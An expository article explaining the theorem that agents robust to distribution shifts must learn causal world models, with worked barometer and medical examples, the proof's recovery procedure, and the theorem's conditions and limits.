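# Theorems that robust agents must learn causal world models, and what they imply about shared concepts and preferences

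## Causal models, robust agents and the argument to be judged

A causal world model is knowledge of what affects what in an environment, and so of what would happen if somebody interfered with it. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that keeps choosing well when its environment changes in many different ways must have learned such a model. Richens and Everitt, who both work at Google DeepMind, built on a mathematical theory of cause and effect developed mainly by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

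A more ambitious argument can start from the theorem. If every sufficiently capable mind has to learn what causes what in the world, and the world is the same for all of them, then they should end up with the same concepts, and perhaps the same values. That would be very good news for anyone who worries that advanced AI systems might understand the world, or want things, in ways foreign to people. Judging the argument requires a few definitions, which are easiest to understand through a small example.

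### Correlation and causation with two variables

Suppose a harbour office keeps a daily record of two things. X is the barometer needle, low (1) or high (0). Y is the weather, stormy (1) or calm (0). Over many years the days divide up like this:

| | Stormy (Y = 1) | Calm (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Needle low (X = 1) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Needle high (X = 0) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The two variables are correlated. Half of all days are stormy, but among days with a low needle the share is 0.4/0.5, or 80%. The table doesn't show why. Perhaps the weather moves the needle, with storms on half of all days and a low needle on 80% of stormy days and 20% of calm ones. Or perhaps the needle causes the weather, with a low needle on half of all days and storms on 80% of those days and 20% of the others. Both explanations produce the same four numbers in the table, and another century of records would only make those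 numbers more precise. Richens and Everitt make the same point about machine learning generally: a system with enough data to learn the joint distribution P(X, Y) still cannot determine which variable causes the other without further assumptions.

Suppose somebody opens the case and jams the needle at low. The standard notation for this is do(X = 1), and the two stories imply different outcomes.

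| | Chance of a storm when the needle happens to be low | Chance of a storm after do(X = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weather moves the needle (Y → X) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Needle makes the weather (X → Y) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Jamming a barometer's needle for a few weeks would show whether the needle affects the weather. In the two-variable case that Richens and Everitt work through, X affects Y exactly when the distribution of Y under do(X = 0) differs from its distribution under do(X = 1), except in a vanishingly small set of finely tuned cases. A third possibility is that a hidden factor drives both variables. In that case, jamming the needle would not change the weather, and changing the weather would not move the needle.

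Hidden factors can make the worse treatment look better, which is a more serious problem than misleading about direction. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, give the example of a clinic where patients' age, U, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth and treatment 1 to everybody else. Patients on treatment 0 recover if U is below 0.4. The cut-off for treatment 1 is lower by a fixed amount, say 0.2, so treatment 1 is worse for anyone whose recovery depends on the choice. But treatment 1 looks better in the records, because a quarter of the patients on it recover and nobody on treatment 0 does. If the whole population received the same treatment, 40% would recover under do(X = 0) and 20% under do(X = 1).

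### What the terms mean

A **causal model**, in the sense the theorems use, has two parts: a graph with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, and the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. The technical name is a causal Bayesian network. The graph may contain no loops, and the joint distribution is the product of the pieces,

$$P(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \prod_i P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i),$$

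where pa_i stands for the values of the direct causes of variable i. What makes the network causal is a rule for interventions: to find the distribution after do(X = x), set X to x and delete the factor for X from the product, leaving every other factor alone. If the weather moves the needle, the product is P(y)P(x | y). Jamming the needle deletes the second factor and leaves P(y), which is why the chance of a storm falls back to 0.5.

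An **intervention** is any outside change to how a variable gets its value. The simplest kind fixes the variable at a constant, as jamming the needle does. A **local intervention** changes one variable by a rule that uses no other variable. Jamming the needle is local, and so is swapping the labels on the dial so that low reads as high. Wiring the needle to a tide gauge is not local, because the reading would then depend on another variable. Richens and Everitt use only local interventions because they are well defined for any graph. A rule that made the weather depend on the needle would create a loop if the needle already depended on the weather, so stating such an intervention would require knowing the graph first. A **mixture of interventions** applies one of several at random with stated probabilities. If the harbour master tosses a coin each morning and holds the needle at low only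 on heads, a low reading goes with a storm 60% of the time, compared with 80% for a working needle and 50% for a jammed one.

The remaining terms concern the agent, here a sailor who looks at the needle each morning and either puts to sea or stays in port. A **policy** is a rule that gives a decision for each thing the agent may observe, such as "sail if the needle is high, otherwise stay". A **utility function** assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. The sailor's utility is 1 for a calm day at sea, 0 for a storm at sea and 0.4 for a day in port whatever the weather. The expected utility of sailing is 0.2 when the needle is low and 0.8 when it is high, compared with 0.4 for staying, so the policy above is the best one available. Its expected utility is 0.6 a day. **Regret** is the expected utility an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. A sailor who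 always puts to sea has an expected utility of 0.5 a day, and therefore a regret of 0.1.

A **distribution shift** is a difference between the conditions an agent learned in and those it acts in. Here interventions produce the difference. Suppose the sailor learns that the needle is stuck at low. If the weather moves the needle, storms still come on half of all days, the reading no longer gives any information about them, and putting to sea (0.5) beats staying (0.4), but the old policy would keep the sailor in port every day. If the needle caused the weather, the jam would bring storms on 80% of days and staying in port would be right. The best decision therefore depends on which way the arrow points, even for two sailors who have read identical records and want identical things.

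A **robust agent** is one whose regret stays below a fixed bound under every distribution shift in a stated set. The bound must hold for every shift because a lucky guess can be enough to handle a single one, such as a jammed barometer. Richens and Everitt give the more realistic example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. The treatment has cured some diseases and caused some side effects, and the doctor must immediately judge who is at risk, without trial and error on the new patients.

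### Three levels of causal question

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels, often called the ladder of causation. The first level covers observation, such as what a symptom tells me about a disease. The second covers intervention, such as whether my headache will go if I take aspirin. The third covers counterfactuals, which ask what would have happened if something in the past had been different, such as whether my headache would have stopped without the aspirin. Answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one. We therefore can't determine the effect of aspirin from records of who took it alone, or use an experiment alone to determine what would have happened to a particular patient on a particular day without the pill. A causal Bayesian network can answer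 questions on the first two levels. Counterfactual questions require a set of equations that determine each variable's value from its causes and unobserved background factors.

### The question in 2024

Pearl has long held that human-level AI needs causal reasoning. In his 2018 paper, he describes the machine learning of its day as almost entirely statistical and argues that no such system could answer a question about an action outside its experience, such as what would happen if a government banned cigarettes. Neither more data nor a better objective would help as long as the system only fitted patterns in what it observed. He argues that robustness also requires causal reasoning, because a machine that learned in one environment can't be expected to do well in a changed one unless it can work out which mechanisms the change affected, and correlations do not contain that information.

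This view draws much of its force from the ladder, but the ladder is a result about answering causal questions, and most agents have to make decisions instead. The sailor never has to state the probability of a storm under do(X = 1), only to choose whether to sail or stay. One might suppose that an agent could get such decisions right while knowing little about causes, and earlier mathematics did not rule this out. Transportability theory had established what causal knowledge a learner needs to carry conclusions from one setting to another, but only for learners whose every assumption is a claim about causal structure. Neural networks have other built-in assumptions, such as a bias towards simple or smooth patterns, and those might be enough in practice. To conclude from transportability theory that all agents need causal models would be, as Richens and Everitt put it, "proof by assumption".

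Another difficulty was that systems nobody had designed to reason about causes were coping rather well with new tasks. Richens and Everitt cite large language models and DeepMind's "generalist agent", a single network that handles many different tasks. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran a sharper test in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They built small worlds of five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph in every episode. An expert first intervened on each variable to see what it did, then used the findings to push a chosen variable as high as possible. A neural network learned only by imitating recordings of this expert, in which D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then put the network into worlds where D was the main influence on E and told it to maximise E. It experimented, found the link and earned close to the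 best possible reward, though it had to be able to intervene at test time and not just observe. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched any of several shortcuts based on correlations or on repeating whatever had worked. A language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict the next word of text, also picked up strategies of this kind from a few worked examples with explanations.

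Pearl has conceded part of this. Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked him whether AI programs were still stuck on the first level, as the two of them had written in a book five years before. Pearl answered that they no longer were, because their data is now text, which can contain what its human authors worked out about interventions and counterfactuals. He still thought that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own. It had eventually explained to him why a prisoner facing two riflemen would have died even if one had held his fire, but he expected it to need coaching from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure. He was describing the ChatGPT of 2023, and a good deal has changed since. His more recent position, in a 2026 podcast interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, rests less on the models' mistakes. He says that language models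 do not break the rules of the ladder, because they summarise judgments that doctors and scientists have already made. He thinks the proper test would be to give a model raw patient data and some experiments to run, but not the articles, and he doubts that it would pass. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) reports a similar suspicion in the research literature, where researchers usually attribute better scores on causal questions to better completion of causal-sounding text.

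Results like those of Lampinen and colleagues make it hard to maintain that engineers must build causal reasoning into a system by hand. They are weaker evidence against the claim that a robust agent must have a causal model, because a system might learn one during training. The imitating network, which found a link absent from everything it had seen, may have done so. The open question in 2024 was whether an agent could adapt to new conditions by some other means, or whether success across enough of them required it to have learned the causes. Richens and Everitt proved that such success does require this, under assumptions that need some care.

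### The argument in four steps

The argument from that theorem to shared values runs as follows:

1. Robust agents learn causal models of their environment.
2. Robust agents in the same environment learn the same causal model.
3. Agents that have learned the same causal model share concepts.
4. Agents that share concepts share values.

Each step needs its own support, and someone could consistently accept the first three and reject the fourth. The first depends on the theorem, on whether any actual person or machine is robust in the strict sense above, and on what "learn" means when the evidence is a pattern of good decisions. The second compares two agents, whereas the theorem compares one agent with its environment. The third uses the word "concept", which appears in none of the definitions, so it needs an account of what a concept is and when two agents have the same one.

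The fourth step goes from what an agent believes to what it wants. In the sailor's case, someone had to specify the utilities separately from the graph and its probabilities. Whether that separation holds for minds in general is disputed. If the orthogonality thesis is right that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, the fourth step does not follow. Richens and Everitt argue for the first step, but they make no case for the third or fourth in the main text of their paper.

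## Checking whether the 2024 theorem applies to an agent

Richens and Everitt's main theorem is about an agent that makes a single decision in an environment that outsiders can tamper with. Richens and Everitt describe this situation with a causal influence diagram, a causal Bayesian network with two extra nodes, D for the agent's decision and U for its utility. The other variables, C, make up the environment. The agent sees some of these variables, and its utility depends on its decision and on some of them, perhaps different ones. In the sailor's case, C contains the needle, which the sailor sees, and the weather, which the sailor doesn't see. The utility depends on the weather and on whether the sailor put to sea.

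The theorem assumes that the task is **unmediated** and has **domain dependence**. A task is unmediated if nothing the decision affects goes on to affect the utility. In symbols, Desc_D ∩ Anc_U = ∅, where Desc_D contains everything the decision affects and Anc_U contains the utility's ancestors (the variables that affect it directly or through a chain of causes). A task has domain dependence if two possible distributions over C have no optimal policy in common.

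**Theorem 1.** Let Σ be the set of all mixtures of local interventions on C, and for each σ in Σ let π*_σ be an optimal policy after σ. For almost all causal influence diagrams M = (G, P) that meet both assumptions, the collection

$$\{\pi^*_\sigma(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D) : \sigma \in \Sigma\}$$

determines the graph G and the joint distribution P over all ancestors of the utility.

If you knew the agent's best action after every possible intervention, you could work out which of the relevant variables affect which, and with what probabilities. For the sailor, this includes the arrow between needle and weather. The needle counts as an ancestor of the utility even if it has no effect on the weather, because it affects what the sailor does. A second theorem covers agents with small regret, whose choices determine the model only approximately.

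### The conditions, and what breaks without them

Some of the theorem's conditions are in the two assumptions and others are in the set-up. To find out whether it applies to a particular agent, one has to ask:

1. Does the decision leave alone every environment variable that matters to the utility?
2. Does the best policy depend on the environment's distribution?
3. Does the variable set include every common cause of the variables in it?
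4. Does whoever wants to recover the model know the utility function?
5. Does the agent choose well under shifts to every environment variable, seen or unseen, and also when somebody hides some of its inputs?
6. Does the agent know which shift has occurred?

Classifying images and diagnosing patients pass the mediation test, because a diagnosis doesn't change which disease the patient has. Most control problems fail it, since a robot or a driver acts in order to change things. In an unmediated task, the environment is the same whichever decision the agent makes, so a choice between two decisions gives information about one unknown distribution. If putting to sea could bring on a storm, sailing and staying would each have their own storm probability, and the proof as written would not work. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop the assumption that the task is unmediated, and Ceriscioli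 and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version of the theorem for mediated tasks.

Domain dependence rules out tasks that are too easy. Suppose a sailor prefers a day in port to even a calm day at sea. Staying in port is then always right, and the sailor can be perfectly robust while knowing nothing about barometers or storms. An earlier workshop paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), notes that anyone who knows the utility function can check whether one decision is always best by going through the combinations of values the function depends on. A task also fails domain dependence if the agent can see everything that matters. A sailor who could see the day's weather before deciding would do best to sail when it was calm, whatever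 had caused the calm. The theorem therefore requires causal knowledge only of agents that must decide without seeing everything relevant.

The condition about common causes is easy to break by accident. Air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storms. If the variable set contains only the needle and the weather, an experimenter who fixes either one will find that the other doesn't respond, and so will draw no arrow between them. A graph with no arrow implies that the two are independent, but they are correlated in the harbour records, so no causal model of those two variables alone is correct. The simple two-variable version of Richens and Everitt's recovery procedure would multiply the separate probabilities and put 0.25 in every cell of the table, where the true figures are 0.4 and 0.1. Adding air pressure to the variable set solves the problem. Richens and Everitt hold that some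 complete set always exists, relying on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that every statistical association has a causal explanation. The sailor doesn't need to see the air pressure, but does need to choose well when somebody changes it.

To apply the theorem, the observer must know the agent's utility function. Suppose the needle jams at low and the sailor stays in port. If a day in port has a utility of 0.4, this choice shows that the chance of a storm is at least 60%. If a day in port were worth 0.7, it would show only that the chance is at least 30%. A timid sailor who expects few storms and a bold one who expects many can make the same choice, so an observer who doesn't know their utilities can't infer the probabilities from it. The observer might be able to find out the utilities by making storms happen on a known share of days and noting when the sailor stops going out.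 The theorem instead takes the utility function as given and derives what the agent must know about the world. Taking it as given is reasonable for a classifier with a published loss function but much less so for a person.

The range of shifts matters because the sailor's usual rule is best whichever way the arrow points until somebody interferes. Shifts in unseen variables matter as much as shifts in visible ones, because a change in a hidden cause of the utility can change which decision is best even if the agent observes no sign of it. The agent must also cope with mixtures of local interventions, which can produce shifts that no single local intervention can. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a coin that always lands heads. A local intervention applies a fixed rule to the result, so it can turn every head into a tail but can't make the coin fair. A mixture that fixes the coin at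 heads with probability 2/3 and at tails with probability 1/3 makes it land heads two times in three, and other mixtures can give any other ratio.

Hiding inputs from the agent is an additional requirement. Richens and Everitt count it as a local intervention, but *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a detailed post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. Holding the needle at a constant value deprives the sailor of its information, but also affects anything else that responds to the needle, such as an alarm wired to it. Covering the dial affects only the sailor, which no rule applied to the needle's value can do. The proof still requires hiding inputs. *Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a follow-up post, shows that the recovery procedure has to set the direct causes of the utility to chosen values. An agent that could see those causes might see a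 value that contradicts the chosen one, so the procedure hides them.

The requirement that the agent knows the shift is perhaps the strangest. Its policy takes the shift itself as an input, π(d | pa_D, σ). Suppose instead that a sailor relies on a needle moved by the weather, and isn't told whether it has jammed. A low reading means an 80% chance of a storm if the needle works and 50% if it has jammed. Relative to the optimal policy, always staying in port on a low reading loses 0.1 a day if the needle has jammed, and always sailing loses 0.1 a day if it hasn't. Tossing a fair coin loses 0.05 either way, and no policy based on the needle alone can guarantee a smaller loss. So no such sailor can be optimal under both conditions, and the theorem doesn't apply. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) keeps the convention that the agent knows the shift. It defines an agent as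 a map from interventions to policies, and calls it robustly capable if its policy is optimal under every shift.

### What "almost all" leaves out

Each variable in the theorem has finitely many possible values, so a finite list of probabilities and utilities specifies a task with a given graph. The theorem can fail only if these numbers satisfy certain exact polynomial equations. The solutions have measure zero, so numbers drawn at random from any smooth distribution would satisfy the equations with probability 0.

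Richens and Everitt illustrate the exceptions with a chain X → Y → U. Y is normally distributed around 0, X sets its variance, and U = D + Y, where D is the agent's decision. Changing X changes the spread of Y but not its mean, so the expected utility of each decision stays the same and the agent's choices carry no information about X. The example is not ideal, because Y adds the same amount to the utility whatever the agent decides. The best decision therefore never depends on Y, and the task already fails domain dependence.

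It is easy to build an exception that meets both assumptions. Suppose the sailor also owns a share in an inland watermill, which pays the same whether the sailor is at sea or at home. The river's level affects the sailor's utility but never affects whether to sail. The sailor could make the best choice under every shift to needle, weather and river without knowing what makes the river rise. This is a measure-zero case because the mill's payment has to be exactly the same for both decisions. But nobody draws utilities at random, and people often seem to care about things that have no bearing on the decision they are making. If the agent may have a little regret, the payments only have to be nearly equal, since ignoring a sufficiently small difference adds less regret than the bound allows.

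### A classifier that has to know which way the arrow points

The theorem is relevant to ordinary machine learning. A classifier predicts a label Y from features X and loses utility when it is wrong. Its prediction doesn't change the label, so the task is unmediated. In the slides for their paper, Richens and Everitt give the example of a medical assistant trained on data from people who take painkillers when they feel ill. Its new user always takes them, on a doctor's orders, because of recurring headaches.

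Suppose that 40% of the people in the training data have some disease, and that 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy take painkillers. Of those on painkillers, 73% are ill, compared with 14% of the rest, so the best rule is to predict illness for anyone on painkillers. It is right 80% of the time. The same figures would fit a world in which painkillers caused the illness. Now consider two shifts. In one, doctors put everyone on painkillers. In the other, 30% of people are chosen at random to be ill, whether or not they take painkillers.

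| Shift | Best prediction if illness leads to painkillers | Best prediction if painkillers lead to illness |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody takes painkillers | Everybody is healthy (60% right) | Everybody is ill (73% right) |
| Outside cause makes 30% ill | Those on painkillers are ill (80% right) | Everybody is healthy (70% right) |

The right response to either shift depends on the direction of the arrow, which can't be determined from the training data however many patients it covers. Richens and Everitt conclude more generally that if a learning algorithm is guaranteed to find optimal policies for all the shifts, its data and assumptions must together determine the causal model. The algorithm computes its policies from that data and those assumptions, and by Theorem 1 the optimal policies determine the causal model. If the data and assumptions don't determine the model, no algorithm is guaranteed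 to find these policies. An algorithm could still guess the direction correctly, or have a built-in bias that happens to suit the environment, but it would then fail in the other world that fits the same data.

A little extra data can settle the direction of causation. Suppose the assistant knows that the outside cause acted on the illness, and can count how many people in the new population take painkillers, without learning who is ill. The share taking them falls from 44% to 38% if illness leads to painkillers, but stays at 44% if painkillers lead to illness. Extra assumptions about how the environment produces its data can also settle the direction, but only if they are true.

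### How the theorem differs from earlier results

Causal researchers already had theorems about moving between environments, known as transportability theory. These theorems establish whether a learner can calculate the expected utility of each decision in a new environment from partial knowledge of that environment and what it knows about the old one, such as its distribution, part of its graph and the results of some experiments. Richens and Everitt's Theorem 1 goes in the opposite direction, from good decisions to the causal graph. It makes no assumption about how the agent arrived at the decisions, so it also covers the neural networks that transportability theory leaves out.

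The causal hierarchy theorem, from Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, makes a claim in Pearl's ladder precise. It shows that in almost all environments, observational data isn't enough to answer every question about interventions, the ladder's second level. This doesn't settle what a robust agent must know, since an agent needs only the answers that affect its decisions, and many agents can experiment as well as observe. Theorem 1 shows that the best decisions under all mixtures of local interventions contain enough information to answer every second-level question about the ancestors of the utility. Richens and Everitt call a set of answers with this property "L2-complete".

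The converse is easier to prove. Anyone with the full causal model can calculate the best policy after any intervention, for any utility function over the same variables. So the information in one agent's robust policy would be enough to find the best policy for an agent with completely different aims.

### Does the set of shifts assume the conclusion?

One possible objection is that Theorem 1 assumes the causal knowledge from the start. An agent that is told exactly what each intervention is, and responds optimally to all of them, seems a lot like an agent that can answer every question about interventions. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* raises a related objection, that mixtures of local interventions can give a variable any distribution, and that the wider the set of shifts, the less the theorem's agent resembles a real one. The post also objects to the agent being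 told what has shifted, and compares the source of this information to a sense organ located outside the world.

Richens and Everitt point out that optimal decisions are only a small part of all the facts about interventions. To find the best decision after a shift, one only has to know how the shift affects the expected utility of each option, so it is surprising that these decisions also determine how two hidden variables affect each other. This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, since nobody could see the theorem just from the definition of a robust agent. But the premise is still demanding, because the agent has to choose correctly for every proportion in which an outsider might mix two interventions. One choice between sailing and staying reveals very little, but the exact proportion at which the agent's choice switches can determine a probability to any number of decimal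 places.

Their answer about the messenger is that known shifts are easier to handle than unknown ones. An agent that copes without the message could also receive it and ignore it, so the theorem applies to that agent too. One of them made the same point in a comment under the post. The logic is sound, but it may extend the theorem to few agents, or none. An agent whose observations don't reveal what has happened, like the sailor with the unreported jam, can't be robust without the message, so in such cases there are no further agents for the theorem to cover. The reply matters more where observations are rich, as they are for a doctor who can examine the patients on a new ward.

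Richens and Everitt also expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still have to know part of the causal model. They base this on their theorem about imperfect agents, in which a looser bound on regret makes the weaker causal relations impossible to recover. But that theorem still requires the agent to handle every shift, only less well, so it supports the expectation only by analogy. The proof of Theorem 1 uses far fewer shifts than the theorem requires, but still a great many, because it has to find the probabilities of each variable with all the others held fixed. For 20 yes-or-no variables, trying every arrangement means 20 × 2¹⁹ cases, or more than ten million, most of which no doctor will ever see. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) later avoided shifts altogether by requiring success at many goals in one fixed environment.

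The sailor example suggests what a partial model might look like. Suppose the only shift in the set is a needle stuck at low, and the sailor correctly puts to sea when it happens. An observer can conclude that the chance of a storm is at most 60% when the needle is stuck. Together with the harbour records, this rules out the hypothesis that the needle causes the weather, which would put the chance at 80%. So one good decision under one shift reveals something about causes. But the sailor could have made it by following the rule "ignore a stuck instrument", and it doesn't show what the sailor would do if somebody changed the air pressure.

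## Recovering the causal model from an agent's choices

Richens and Everitt prove their theorem by giving a procedure. An observer who knows the utility function and the list of variables, and who can find out what the agent would do after any intervention, can use it to recover the causal graph and its probabilities. If the observer changes the conditions gradually, the agent will at some point switch from one decision to another, and at that point the two decisions must be equally good. This gives an equation that the observer can solve for an unknown probability. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) describes the proof as repeated use of this one trick.

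### A doctor and two hidden conditions

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who decides whether to prescribe pain relief to patients whose diseases nobody can observe directly. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from their paper.

Let X be an infection and Y an inflammation, each either present (1) or absent (0). The doctor can see neither. A painkiller costs the patient 0.4 in side effects and brings relief of 0 to 1, depending on which conditions the patient has. Subtracting the cost from the relief gives the gain from treating:

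| | No inflammation (Y = 0) | Inflammation (Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No infection (X = 0) | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Infection (X = 1) | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The observer knows these four numbers and knows that the doctor always makes the best choice. The observer doesn't know how common the conditions are or whether either one causes the other. In fact, half of all patients have the infection, and the infection raises the probability of inflammation from 0.25 under do(X = 0) to 0.75 under do(X = 1).

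The observer first picks a shift, say do(X = 0). The doctor hears that somebody has cleared every infection on the ward, and decides not to treat. If p is the unknown chance of inflammation on this ward, the expected gain from treating is −0.4(1 − p) + 0.2p, or −0.4 + 0.6p. The doctor's choice shows that the gain is negative, so p is below two thirds.

Next, the observer looks for a second shift with a different best decision. On a ward where every patient has both conditions, do(X = 1, Y = 1), treating gains 0.6. The observer can get this from the table without asking the doctor, because fixing both variables leaves no unknown probabilities. Such a shift must exist, because otherwise "don't treat" would be right whatever the patients had, which domain dependence rules out.

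The observer then mixes the two shifts. A proportion q of the patients get the first intervention and the rest get the second. The doctor knows q but can't tell which patients are which, so the expected gain from treating a patient is

$$q\,(-0.4 + 0.6p) + (1 - q)\,0.6.$$

When q is 0 the doctor treats, and when q is 1 the doctor doesn't. The gain falls in a straight line in between, so it crosses zero exactly once. The observer finds that the doctor's choice flips at q = 12/17, or about 0.706. If G stands for the expected gain under do(X = 0), then

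$$\tfrac{12}{17}\,G + \tfrac{5}{17}\times 0.6 = 0,$$

which gives G = −0.25 and therefore p = 0.25. In general, if the flip comes at q\* and the gain under the second shift is g, the expected gain under the first is −g(1 − q\*)/q\*.

The same method works if the doctor has more than two options. The expected utility of each option is a straight line in q, and the best option is the one whose line is highest. As q increases, an option that stops being best never becomes best again, so there are fewer flips than options, and each flip gives an equation.

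Richens and Everitt locate the flip by drawing many random values of q and counting how often the agent makes the decision that suits the second shift. (Their simplified version of the proof has the direction of the flip backwards, but the full version is right.) If the agent never made mistakes, an observer could find the flip much faster by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, with twenty questions being enough to locate it to within one part in a million.

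The same steps with three other starting shifts give the rest of the model:

| First shift (weight q) | Doctor's choice | Second shift (weight 1 − q) | Flip at q = | Expected gain under first shift | Probability recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| do(X = 0) | Don't treat | do(X = 1, Y = 1) | 12/17 | −0.25 | Y = 1: 0.25 |
| do(X = 1) | Treat | do(X = 0, Y = 0) | 1/2 | 0.40 | Y = 1: 0.75 |
| do(Y = 0) | Don't treat | do(X = 1, Y = 1) | 2/3 | −0.30 | X = 1: 0.50 |
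| do(Y = 1) | Treat | do(X = 0, Y = 0) | 1/2 | 0.40 | X = 1: 0.50 |

Changing the infection changes the chance of inflammation, but changing the inflammation leaves the chance of infection at one half. The observer can therefore infer, without examining any patients, that the arrow runs from X to Y. Multiplying the inferred P(X) and P(Y | X) gives the joint distribution: 37.5% of patients have both conditions, 37.5% have neither, and 12.5% have each one alone.

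A second hospital could have exactly the same patient records even though inflammation causes infection there instead. Half the patients have the inflammation, and the infection follows in 75% of those and 25% of the others. After each of the four starting shifts, the best decision is the same as at the first hospital, so the doctor's choices in the second column of the table aren't enough to tell the two hospitals apart. The flips are enough, because they come at 0.71, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.50 in the first hospital and at 0.86, 0.67, 0.63 and 0.44 in the second. This is why mixtures of interventions matter so much to the proof.

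### Working back from the utility

Both of the doctor's variables affect the utility directly. In a realistic environment, most causes affect it only indirectly, and the procedure finds them by working backwards. The observer already knows the direct causes, since they are the inputs to the utility function. The observer then uses the flips to find what causes those variables, then what causes their causes, until no ancestors are left.

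Suppose some patients have drunk from a contaminated well (Z = 1), which affects them only by making infection more likely. In truth, 40% of patients have drunk from it. Of these, 80% are infected, compared with 30% of the others, so half of all patients are again infected.

The observer first finds out how infection depends on the well by fixing the inflammation at Y = 1, so that the expected gain from treating is 0.2 plus 0.4 times the chance of infection. The observer then sets Z to each of its values in turn and mixes each intervention with do(X = 0, Y = 0). With Z = 0, the doctor's choice flips at q = 5/9, so the expected gain is 0.32 and the chance of infection is 30%. With Z = 1, it flips at q = 10/23, so the expected gain is 0.52 and the chance of infection is 80%. The two chances differ, so there is an arrow from the well to the infection.

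To find how many patients have drunk from the well, the observer keeps the inflammation fixed but leaves the well alone. The flip comes at 1/2, so the expected gain is 0.40. This must be an average of 0.32, for patients who haven't drunk from the well, and 0.52, for those who have. The share who have is therefore

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.32}{0.52 - 0.32} = 0.4.$$

The general proof repeats this calculation along every chain of causes that leads to the utility. Take a chain $C_k \to \dots \to C_1 \to U$, and suppose the observer has already found the probabilities for every variable in it except $C_k$. The observer fixes all the variables outside the chain. If $C_k$ has more than two possible values, a local intervention leaves one of them, c′, as it is and turns all the others into a single value c″, so that only one probability is unknown. A flip then gives Q, the difference in expected utility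 between two decisions. Write β(c) for what that difference would be if $C_k$ had the value c. The observer can calculate β(c) from the probabilities further down the chain, and the unknown probability is

$$P(c' \mid \mathrm{pa}_k) = \frac{Q - \beta(c'')}{\beta(c') - \beta(c'')}.$$

The formula fails if β(c′) and β(c″) are equal, because the observer would have to divide by zero. Equality would mean the difference between the two values of $C_k$ never mattered to the choice. This is one reason the theorem needs the qualifier "almost all".

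Fixing the variables outside the chain also separates direct causes from indirect ones. The well causes infections, which cause inflammation. But if the observer holds the infection at X = 0, the chance of inflammation is 0.25 whether or not the patient has drunk from the well, so there is no arrow from Z to Y. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) explain this point in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* and work through a smaller case. Their agent earns a point when its decision matches a hidden variable Y. Under do(X = 0), its choice flips at q = 5/7, which gives a probability of 7/10 that Y is 0. Under do(X = 1), the probability is 1/10, so X is a direct cause of Y. Their version of the procedure also lets the observer enter known links, which leaves fewer flips to find.

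Variables that are relevant only because the agent sees them, like the sailor's barometer needle, need a slightly different step. Suppose the doctor can take patients' temperatures, and that a fever has no effect on how well the painkiller works. The observer lets the doctor see only the temperature, and sets up a mixed ward. A proportion q of the patients have neither condition, and nobody interferes with their temperature. The rest have both conditions, and the observer gives them all a fever. A fever is then a clue about which group a patient belongs to, and the clue is stronger the less often patients with neither condition run a fever anyway.

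If the doctor's decision for feverish patients flips at q = 15/16, the fever rate among patients with neither condition must be 10%. At that value of q, 150 out of 160 patients have neither condition, and 15 of those have a fever. The other ten have both conditions and a fever. Treating all 25 feverish patients loses 15 × 0.4 = 6 and gains 10 × 0.6 = 6, so the net gain is zero. If the rate were 20%, the decision would flip at a q of about 0.88.

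### A doctor who makes mistakes

So far we have assumed a perfect doctor. Richens and Everitt's second theorem covers agents that are allowed some regret, which is the more interesting case for anyone applying the result to real people or machines.

**Theorem 2.** For almost all causal influence diagrams M = (G, P) that meet the two assumptions of Theorem 1, suppose an agent's regret is at most δ after every mixture of local interventions. Then its policies determine an approximate causal model M′ = (G′, P′) with

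$$|P'(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) - P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)| \le \gamma(\delta),$$

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows linearly in δ as long as δ is small compared with the expected utility of the best policy. The graph G′ may leave out some arrows of G, but it contains no arrow that G lacks.

The doctor example shows where the errors come from. If the doctor's regret may be as high as 0.06, the doctor may treat or not whenever the gain or loss from treating is at most 0.06. In the mixture of do(X = 0) and do(X = 1, Y = 1), this is true for every q between 0.635 and 0.776, so the doctor might switch anywhere in that range.

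Suppose the observer happens to see the switch at the true point, 0.706. The observer can't assume that the expected gain was zero there, only that it was within 0.06 of zero. Dividing by q puts the expected gain under do(X = 0) within 0.085 of −0.25. The chance of inflammation could then be anything from 0.11 to 0.39. If all four flips appear at their true points, the ranges are as follows:

| Probability | True value | Range if regret is at most 0.06 |
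|---|---|---|
| Y = 1 under do(X = 0) | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.39 |
| Y = 1 under do(X = 1) | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| X = 1 under do(Y = 0) | 0.50 | 0.05 to 0.95 |
| X = 1 under do(Y = 1) | 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.80 |

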